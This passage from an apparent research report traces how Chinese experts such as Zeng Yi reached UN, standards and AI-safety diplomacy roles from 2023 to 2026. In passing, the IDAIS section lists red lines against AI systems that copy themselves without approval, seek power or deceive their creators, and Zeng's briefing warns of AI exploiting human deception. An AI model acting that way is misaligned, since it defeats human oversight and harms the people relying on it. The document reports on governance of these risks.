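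By December 2025, more than 100 Chinese experts were registered with SC 42, and Chinese convenors led two of its five working groups, those on data and on computational approaches. The figures come from the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. Chinese experts had by then led six published documents and were leading five more, including one on managing the risks of generative AI. Their work on generative AI brings them closer to the models at issue in frontier diplomacy, although such guidance may well deal mostly with false or harmful content.

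Some of the motives for work on the same subject were domestic. Experts from Alibaba Cloud were contributing to the international document while drafting a Chinese national standard from its framework. They expected to change so much that the result would not count as an adoption of the ISO text. Many of their Chinese colleagues wanted to publish the national version first, to gain an early advantage at home. International standards also influence Chinese ones. In October 2025 China published a national standard on assessing AI risk management, and its description of the process draws on the ISO/IEC standard that Deussen had edited for Germany.

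Zeng and his co-authors treat standards as one part of a country's readiness for frontier AI risks. They assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical safety, evaluation and verification. They want governments to coordinate safety evaluations so that the results are comparable, and to make standard methods available to more countries. The engineers of SC 42 are obvious candidates to write those methods.

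## United Nations appointments on AI from 2023 to 2026

UN appointments are the most likely place to find any link between service on an ethics body before 2023 and later diplomacy. In July 2023, Zeng Yi briefed the Security Council at its first formal meeting on AI. In October, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him and Zhang Linghan, a law professor from Beijing, to the UN Advisory Body on AI. When the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel in February 2026, its two members from China were Song Haitao and Wang Jian. The Chinese engineers on standards committees took no part in the UN's new work on AI.

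### Who invited Zeng to the Security Council

The United Kingdom held the Security Council's monthly presidency in July 2023 and used it to hold a meeting on AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council, the meeting was a signature event of the presidency and part of a wider British campaign. In March the government had published a white paper on regulating AI, and in June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced an AI safety summit for the autumn.

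Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, announced the speakers in a *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). They were Guterres, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Like Zeng, Clark had served on an early ethics body, in his case the OECD's expert group.

British officials introduced Zeng by his academic affiliations rather than his work for UNESCO or the WHO. Woodward called him a professor at the Institute of Automation. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly, who chaired the meeting, gave only Zeng's name and institute, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). The UK government's press release *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation* gave the fullest description, calling him the director of a laboratory for brain-inspired AI and co-director of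 the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance.

Zeng's ties to Britain are probably the best explanation for the invitation, since British officials who wanted a speaker from China in 2023 could find him without the UN's help. Zeng and Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, launched the joint centre in Beijing in November 2019. According to the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, the British embassy's head of digital and cyber policy and the deputy director of a research centre at China's science ministry attended the launch. Over the next two years, Zeng ran workshops with Cambridge researchers, wrote a paper with some of them on cooperation between cultures, and took part in a policy dialogue between the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

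Zeng's UN seats may still have reassured the British. Anyone who checked the *Yi Zeng* page of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence would have found the UNESCO and health expert groups listed in the same biography as the joint centre. But the British didn't mention these groups at the UN meeting, where they were the obvious credentials to cite. The omission is only weak evidence that the seats didn't matter to them, because short introductions leave out most things. Cleverly introduced Clark, for example, simply as a co-founder of Anthropic.

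It is unclear whether British diplomats consulted Beijing about the choice. They had good reason to avoid a speaker Beijing disliked, since China is a permanent member of the Council and Cleverly wanted "the widest coalition" on AI before the summit. At the meeting, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked both Zeng and Clark for their insights.

### Extinction, human control and the role of the UN

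Zeng told the Council that he was giving his "personal view". He argued that current AI systems, including generative ones, process information without understanding it, so people should not trust them to make decisions. He said humans should have real control over all AI-enabled weapons, which an operator overloaded with information would not have. He wanted people to keep the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons. He also wanted to keep AI out of negotiations between countries, because it might exploit human failings such as deception and distrust.

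He then said "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he argued, people had found no protection against an AI system that exploits human weaknesses and does not even know what death means. In the long term, he argued, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades. He thought people might have to change how they treat one another and other species, an idea close to the "harmonious" AI he had promoted since 2018.

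The long-term argument is familiar and resembles Stuart Russell's warning in Geneva about machines with the wrong purpose. The near-term claim is more surprising and less well supported. Zeng did not explain how a system that manipulates people would cause human extinction, although his remarks on diplomacy and nuclear weapons suggest one way.

Of the three briefers, only Zeng spoke of extinction. Guterres mentioned "existential risks" but attributed the warning to the creators of generative AI. Clark focused on misuse, unpredictable behaviour and the lack of any agreed way to test advanced systems. The British had used the term "AI frontier risks" in their concept note for the meeting, but their examples were mostly about misuse: biological threats, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. They mentioned only briefly that experts feared more general AI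 could endanger humanity.

Zeng was closer to the official Chinese position on institutions. He said that the UN "must play a central role" in setting up a framework for AI, and suggested that the Council create a working group on AI for peace and security, where experts might agree more easily than diplomats. China also prefers the UN, but so did Guterres, who told the same meeting that it was the ideal place for global standards.

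Zeng's concern about control was also compatible with Beijing's statements. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American institute MIRI, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes Zhang Jun warning against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse" and saying that people should be able to stop it at critical moments. Zeng's language was stronger, but apparently acceptable to the authorities. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published his text the next day, according to a note under Zeng's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). MIRI quotes the passage on extinction from the newspaper's version.

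The briefing drew little on the UN texts Zeng had helped write. Superintelligence was a subject of his 2018 paper and the Beijing AI Principles, but not of UNESCO's Recommendation. He described software his institute had built to find similarities between World Heritage Sites, one of its projects for carrying out the Recommendation, but did not mention that he had helped draft it. A few minutes earlier, Guterres had named the Recommendation as one of the existing starting points for governing AI.

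### How Guterres chose the Advisory Body

At the same meeting Guterres announced that he was convening an advisory board on AI. The UN Secretariat then published a call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (United Nations), which closed on 31 August 2023. Anyone could nominate an expert, and experts could nominate themselves. The Secretariat wanted leading experts in relevant fields who would serve in a personal capacity, and it aimed for a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines. It would judge nominees by their "suitability, capacity and willingness" to contribute.

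In Global Partners Digital's *Letter re High Level Advisory Board on AI* (2023), several civil society organisations complained to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that three weeks was too short for them to agree on joint candidates. They also objected that the UN had not explained its selection criteria or procedure in enough detail.

The UN received more than 2,000 nominations, according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The advisory body's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, give a lower figure of over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, perhaps because some people received more than one nomination. Guterres appointed 39 people from 33 countries on 26 October. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists three members under the United States and two each under China, India and Japan.

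The UN had less than two months between the close of nominations and the final list, so its officials probably found it easier to choose people they already recognized. Zeng had just spoken to the Security Council alongside Guterres. Gill, who became one of the 39 members, also knew the field well from his work on the digital cooperation panel. But there is no public record of who nominated Zeng or Zhang Linghan, or of which other Chinese candidates the officials considered.

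### Zhang Linghan's route

The official biographies of the two Chinese members in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* have little in common. Zeng's lists his laboratory and research centres first, then his seats on Chinese government committees, then the expert groups at UNESCO and the WHO. It includes AI safety among his interests.

Zhang's career was almost entirely in China. She is a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law and has written books on liability for virtual property and on the regulation of algorithms. She sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry and has contributed to Chinese legislation. The only foreign post in her biography is a period as a visiting scholar at Cornell University. The biography lists no earlier role in a multilateral body, and there is no sign of one elsewhere, so she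 appears to have got the same UN seat as Zeng without previous UN service.

Several things could explain her appointment. By 2023 China had rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and a Chinese specialist in algorithm law was as well placed as almost anyone to explain them to foreigners. The UN also wanted a mix of disciplines and a gender balance, and she complemented a male computer scientist on both counts. Her place on official committees suggests that the Chinese government did not object.

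Zhang's public remarks do not suggest that the UN chose her for her knowledge of frontier AI risk. In a 2023 interview, *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus*, Global Times asked her about a claim that people in China voiced less concern about advanced AI than people in the West. She replied that China was still a follower in the AI industry, and that this made the Western concern easier to understand. She talked in more detail about offensive slang, translation errors and data regulation. She did support international cooperation on AI risks, and thought countries were most likely to agree on new institutions within the UN.

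She also told the paper that she felt honoured to represent China, although Guterres had appointed her to serve in a personal capacity. The remark need not mean that she took instructions, since an expert in any country might say something similar to a national newspaper.

### Three of UNESCO's 24 drafters

At least three members of UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group joined the Advisory Body: Zeng; Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who had led the group; and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist and member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council. This count is based on the official biographies, so it would miss any member whose biography omits the UNESCO role.

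Apparently only three of the 24 UNESCO drafters, or one in eight, got a seat, compared with about one in fifty nominations overall. This comparison exaggerates how much serving at UNESCO helped, because the drafters were already prominent in AI ethics when the agency chose them. The number of drafters who were candidates in 2023 is also unknown.

Still, the overlap suggests that the UN tends to appoint people it already knows, and not only those from China. The three came from South Africa, Saudi Arabia and China. Officials who needed regional balance may have had fewer experienced AI ethicists to choose from outside the West, which would have made previous service a greater advantage there. UNESCO and Guterres may also have used similar criteria and independently chosen some of the same people.

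The UN also appointed people with experience outside its own agencies. Four members of the Advisory Body mention work for the Global Partnership on AI in their biographies: Vilas Dhar, Virginia Dignum, Arisa Ema and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye. That is one more than the number of UNESCO drafters on the body, though the partnership had a wider pool of experts in its working groups. Chinese scholars had little access to this route. A seat at UNESCO or the WHO may therefore have helped Zeng more than it would have helped a European or Japanese candidate, who had other ways to become known internationally.

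### What the Advisory Body wrote about frontier risk

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members accepted part of the case for worrying about advanced systems, writing that nobody understood the inner workings of AI well enough to control its outputs fully or predict how it would develop. But most of the report is about unequal access, human rights and the exclusion of poorer countries from decisions. Its long list of what AI might harm includes human dignity, democracy and financial stability, but has no separate entry for human survival.

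They also commissioned a survey. In May 2024, 348 experts rated how worried they were that each of fourteen kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The table gives the share who were "concerned" or "very concerned" about some of these harms.

| Kind of harm | Share concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the reliability of information | 78% |
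| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control therefore ranked second to last. The result is weak evidence about the long-term danger that Zeng had described to the Security Council, because the question covered only 18 months. An expert who expected a superintelligence in ten years could honestly have answered "not concerned". The organisers also invited people largely from the contacts of Gill's office and the Advisory Body, so the answers may partly reflect the interests of people already working on AI governance at the UN.

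Some of the recommendations could help with frontier risk. The members wanted an independent scientific panel to publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, with extra reports when new dangers emerged. They proposed a regular policy dialogue in which governments could volunteer information about AI incidents too serious for their own agencies to handle. They also called for a ban on letting AI make decisions to kill, and urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

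Zeng had made a similar argument about weapons in 2023, but Guterres had asked for the same treaty. Another member interested in human extinction, Jaan Tallinn, was an engineer who had helped to build Skype and had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The members described their report as a "majority consensus" that no one had to endorse in every detail, and they did not record who had argued for what. They gave extinction much less prominence in the report than Zeng had in New York.

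### The Scientific Panel and its two members from China

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, following the Advisory Body's recommendation. This time governments had a formal say in the membership. Guterres would propose 40 people and the Assembly would appoint them, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel*. The call was open until 31 October and covered technical subjects as well as ethics, governance and risk assessment. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed all 40 for three years from 12 February, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. China, Germany and the United States had two members each.

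Neither Chinese member is known to have taken part in the UN's earlier work on AI ethics. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Wang Jian as the founder and architect of Alibaba Cloud, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and, since July 2023, director of the research institute Zhejiang Lab. Song Haitao's entry mentions work that connects technical innovation with policy-making and industry, and contributions to "global AI governance and cooperation", but names no employer or international body.

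Wang has had one recent role with an international side. *Wuzhen Summit* (Jiang and Cao, 2024) reports that in November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced an AI Experts Committee of about 170 specialists, with Wang as chief expert. The members included foreigners, among them the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had sat on the UN Advisory Body. The regulator meant the committee to promote China's view of how the world should govern AI, so Wang's post is better evidence that Beijing trusts him than that he is recognized abroad. Founding a large cloud-computing business would have given him a technical reputation even without the post.

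| Expert | UN appointment | Earlier multilateral role on AI | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Advisory Body, 2023 | UNESCO and WHO expert groups | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Zhang Linghan | Advisory Body, 2023 | None known | Professor, China University of Political Science and Law |
| Song Haitao | Scientific Panel, 2026 | None known | Not given in the UN biography |
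| Wang Jian | Scientific Panel, 2026 | None known | Founder of Alibaba Cloud; director of Zhejiang Lab |

Three of the four joined a UN body on AI without having held an earlier seat. Such a seat was clearly not a requirement for Chinese candidates, though it could still have helped Zeng.

Zeng is not on the Scientific Panel, although his fields matched the call for candidates and no known rule barred former members of the Advisory Body. The UN has not said whether he applied or was nominated, so it is unclear whether Guterres's staff considered him.

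His absence looks less significant because none of the Advisory Body's 39 members is on the panel. The others absent include Ruttkamp-Bloem, Al-Abdulkarim, Tallinn and Zhang Linghan. The organisers may have wanted new people, or former members may have thought it improper to seek seats on a panel they had proposed. The work also differed, since the United Nations describes the Advisory Body as a temporary group on international cooperation, whereas the panel assesses scientific evidence every year. The UN's apparent habit in 2023 of reusing familiar experts did not extend to this panel.

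Zeng had also kept his other positions, and nothing in them or in his later public activity suggests a demotion. He is a senior fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, according to UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*, and was nominated to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. MIRI lists him among the leaders of the Chinese AI safety institute founded in February 2025. In April 2026, two months after the UN panel was appointed, he publicly discussed superintelligence with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

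### Rival explanations for Zeng's prominence in 2023

Zeng's warnings about AI best fit the timing of the Security Council invitation. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. At the end of May he signed the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The British meeting took place seven weeks later. Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety and would have found it useful that a scientist from a Chinese state academy shared a concern often described as Western. However, no British official gave this as the reason, and Zhang Linghan's appointment to the Advisory Body that autumn shows that the UN did not require a record of such warnings.

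Zeng's signatures were consistent with what he had published in 2018 and 2019. Those publications probably also helped him get the UNESCO and WHO seats, so they could explain both his early UN service and his later prominence, even if the service had no effect of its own. This is the strongest objection to the claim that his standing carried over from those bodies.

Zeng's fluent English made him easier to invite. Zhang Jun spoke in Chinese, according to the Council's record, while Zeng evidently spoke in English, and Xu Guibao's talk in Geneva in 2017 had shown how badly a talk could go without it. But many Chinese academics speak good English, so the skill narrowed the field without explaining why he in particular was chosen. He was also acceptable to Beijing, which had apparently trusted him to represent it at UNESCO. Neither the British nor Guterres seems likely to have chosen a Chinese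 scientist who was openly at odds with the government, but hundreds of scientists were not, so this doesn't explain the choice of Zeng either.

The case that Zeng's earlier UN service helped him is stronger for his appointment to the Advisory Body than for his invitation to the Security Council. UN officials had seen him work in two expert groups, two of his fellow drafters were appointed with him, and his official biography cites both groups. The British knew him through Cambridge and mentioned neither group. Even if UNESCO had never appointed him, he could well have received the British invitation because of the joint centre, the Beijing principles and the two signatures.

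That invitation may have contributed to his next appointment, since he appeared before Guterres shortly before nominations for the Advisory Body opened. Later biographies make it hard to separate his roles. UNIDIR lists his work for UNESCO, the WHO, the Advisory Body and the Security Council together. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* introduces him as the founding dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety and still includes his UN, UNESCO and WHO roles. By then, someone who wanted a speaker from China on AI could have chosen him because of any of these roles.

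## The Bletchley summit, the International AI Safety Report and scientists' dialogues

Zeng Yi was one of a small group of Chinese experts who regularly discussed frontier AI risk with foreigners after 2023. Most of the others had never served on an international AI ethics body. They include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. If they played as large a part in these discussions as Zeng, or a larger one, his seats at UNESCO and the WHO can't have been necessary for his role.

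### Who came to Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its decision to invite China was controversial at home. According to Guernsey Press (2023), Downing Street argued that all the world's leaders in AI had to be there, but did not disclose who would come from each country. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who led the summit, had limited it to "about 100 attendees".

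The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed governments and organisations, names five from China: the government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety. Tsinghua University is not on the list, although most of the Chinese academics who later became prominent in this field work there. UNESCO and the ITU were invited in their own right.

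Beijing chose its own delegate, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening session, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). On the second day Britain held a smaller meeting for "like-minded" participants and did not list China among them. Wu's ministry said afterwards that he had attended anyway, but he was not in the official photograph (The Japan Times, 2023). Britain apparently wanted China at the summit but did not want to be seen treating it as a partner.

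Britain presumably chose the four organisations, and each of them probably decided whom to send. Concordia AI sent its chief executive, Brian Tse. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*, doesn't name the people who went for the academy, Alibaba or Tencent. Zeng is the obvious candidate from the academy, since he worked there and British ministers had invited him to brief the Security Council less than four months earlier. If he did go, that invitation and his research centre with Cambridge explain it better than his work for UNESCO. The other three organisations had little to do with the early ethics bodies. Alibaba and Tencent were building large models, and Tse had specialised in AI safety when few others in China had.

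### China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report

After Bletchley, the British government asked the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international review of the evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Governments and international organisations nominate representatives to its advisory panel, who advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. The UK government's notice on the panel's membership, *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, lists Zeng as China's nominee. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and the UN's was Amandeep Singh Gill, who had served with Zeng on the UN Advisory Body.

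Zeng therefore sat on this panel as a state nominee, and his seat is little evidence of what foreigners thought of him. But his earlier UN work could have helped him indirectly. Chinese officials had good reason to pick someone who had already represented China among foreign scientists at UNESCO and whom the UN kept appointing. They could have sent an official instead of a professor, as several countries did (France sent its national coordinator for AI), and no Chinese ministry has explained the choice.

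Other Chinese contributors did not need a nomination. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among its senior advisers, whom it describes as leading international researchers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for both this edition and the first, published in January 2025. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin probably came to advise Bengio through a meeting on AI risk that he had organised with them in October 2023, before work on the report began.

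*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists Zeng among the panel members. China is still among the countries that nominated members, but the United States no longer is. Bengio and his co-writers narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. This moved the report away from the subjects Zeng had worked on at UNESCO. He had limited influence on the text because the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion.

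### Five dialogues and their Chinese signatories

The meeting that Bengio organised with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The participants published their statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. They wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and called on governments to register the most capable models and on developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

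No government appointed the participants. The conveners worked with Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the American non-profit FAR AI and the foundation that runs Ditchley. The conveners presumably chose the guests, so the two Chinese scientists among them would have had a say in which of their compatriots came. The table lists the signatories who worked at institutions in mainland China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* is the source for the first four meetings.

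| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Edward Tian |
| Venice, September 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
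| Shanghai, July 2025 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Brian Tse |
| London, April 2026 | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, possibly with others |

Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice meeting, but whether he signed there is slightly uncertain. The dialogues' own list for that meeting leaves him out, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR AI's website, marks him as a signatory. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, also signed at Ditchley Park, in Venice and in Shanghai.

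The Chinese share of signatories grew from four of 19 at Ditchley Park to 15 of 32 in Shanghai. In Beijing, the organisers brought in people who ran or built AI systems, including Zhang Peng of the model developer Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. The participants agreed on "red lines" that developers should not cross, such as building systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

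The Shanghai list includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. Wei also works on AI standards, and he comes closest to linking that field with the scientists' dialogues. But he joined late, after CAICT had begun to test models and organise safety commitments by Chinese companies, which gave the organisers a more immediate reason to invite him than his standards work did.

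The Shanghai list does not include Zeng, or Zhang Hongjiang and others from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The United States had by then put the academy on a trade blacklist, which may have made Western organisers more careful. Zeng worked elsewhere, so the blacklist would not explain his absence. He may have been busy, or unwilling to sign that text.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement deals mostly with cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories expected that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories.

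There is little sign that Zeng's early seats at UNESCO and the WHO got him invited to Ditchley Park. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the organisers listed him as a professor and laboratory director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founding director of a Center for Long-term AI, but did not mention either ethics group. For the Beijing and Venice meetings they added his membership of the UN Advisory Body, which Guterres had announced a week after the Ditchley meeting, so they evidently thought this more recent UN appointment worth citing. By October 2023 Zeng had also signed two widely publicised warnings about advanced AI, which was a better qualification for the Ditchley meeting than his membership of either ethics group.

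### The people without early seats

Yao has the strongest scientific reputation in the group. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. At Tsinghua he founded an undergraduate class whose graduates run some of China's leading AI start-ups, and he now heads the university's AI college. Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024. Yao has also been unusually blunt about the danger of advanced AI, which he compared at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 to a new species far more powerful than people. He said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

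Zhang Ya-Qin worked in industry, rising to president of Baidu, before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Neither he nor Yao is known to have held a role in a multilateral body on AI ethics before 2023, but foreign scientists would have known who they were without one.

Fu Ying came from government, where she was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. Because these talks are unofficial, participants can explore ideas that their governments have not approved. In 2019 Fu also led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Her experience was therefore close to that of people in the ethics bodies, but she had gained it in the foreign ministry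 and in private talks with Americans.

Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang are harder to classify because both had spoken in Geneva in 2017, but neither had helped draft an international text there. Having spoken in Geneva explains little about the first dialogue. Xue, who had shared a session with Russell in 2017, did not sign at Ditchley Park, and neither of the two Chinese conveners had spoken in Geneva that year. Xue joined in Beijing five months later. By then he had chaired the national expert committee for years, and its 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control.

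| Expert | Main source of reputation | Multilateral AI ethics role before 2023 | Dialogue statements signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award | None known | All five |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | President of Baidu | None known | All five |
| Fu Ying | Vice foreign minister; unofficial talks with Americans | None known | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Public policy; chair of the national expert committee | Speaker in Geneva only | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
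| Zhang Hongjiang | Industry; founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Speaker in Geneva only | Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice |
| Zeng Yi | Research on AI ethics and brain-inspired AI | UNESCO and WHO expert groups | Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice |

Zeng had no advantage over the others here. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped start the dialogues and signed more of the statements than he did. Foreign scientists chose them as advisers without waiting for Beijing to nominate them.

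But each of the others had won a Turing Award, run a large company or served as a vice minister, and Zeng had done none of these. His UN appointments may have partly made up for this and put him on the same lists as much better-known people. His publications on superintelligence and his ties to Cambridge could have done the same, so the comparison does not show how much the appointments contributed. A better test would be to compare him with a Chinese scholar who had similar publications but no UN appointments. No clear example exists, perhaps because very few people in China were writing in English about superintelligence in 2018.

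### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and other countries followed. China responded with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which first appeared in public in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It draws on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese documents and news reports.

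They single out four people who helped build the association: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng. The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute became public in June 2024, when Chinese speakers at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference welcomed a suggestion that China should have one. That month Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for a Chinese institute. The Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of a system to supervise AI safety the same month. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the institute, and some put up websites claiming the role.

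The government apparently avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA brings together eight existing institutions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. They include Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of AI and the institute where Zeng works. Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the launch.

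Abroad, the association presents itself as China's equivalent of the British and American institutes. Fu, who is not named on its website, made this comparison in Paris and in an article in the South China Morning Post, where she wrote that the association had been "established with government support". The website existed only in English when Singer and colleagues examined it. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the difference may be deliberate, since foreign counterparts care more about safety and the Chinese authorities more about growth.

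CnAISDA resembles the foreign institutes only to a limited extent. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models, although some of its members did. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, called it "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body". Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Its launch document gives the UN the central role in global governance, as Beijing usually does, but also gives national safety institutes a part. It calls for early warnings about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

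In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the association took over voluntary safety commitments that Chinese developers had first made through an industry alliance. The second round gave slightly more attention to frontier risks. DeepSeek, the best-known of the original signatories, did not join it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

Singer and colleagues argue that contact with foreigners helped this group persuade Beijing to take catastrophic risk seriously. They stress the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the Ditchley meeting and Bletchley, but UNESCO and the WHO play no part in their account. Their profile of Zeng covers his UN Advisory Body membership, the Security Council briefing and the International AI Safety Report, but leaves out both expert groups. They were writing about catastrophic risk and had little reason to discuss hospital software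 or data protection, so the omission does not prove that the groups did nothing for him. But they reconstructed his route into this work from interviews, which suggests that the groups were not an important part of it.

Singer and colleagues' account is fairly sympathetic to the people it describes, and Singer later joined the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. But they openly acknowledge another possible reading, that the party backed the association mainly to get a place in the talks.

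One detail suggests that Zeng's UN connections mattered. In a speech at the UN in September 2024, five months before the launch, he showed a slide describing a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. He could present the plan there because he was already well known at the UN. His UN work from 2023 onwards is enough to explain why he was well known, though his UNESCO and WHO seats may have helped him get that work.

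### The Capitol Hill discussion

On the evening of 29 April 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI. His guests were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The two Chinese experts joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) gives the date in Beijing, where it was already the morning of 30 April.

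Sanders introduced Xue and Zeng only by their institutions, Tsinghua and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng recalled his Security Council briefing of three years earlier when he argued that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Xue referred to the national committee on which he and Zeng had worked. Neither mentioned UNESCO, the WHO or the 2017 summit in Geneva.

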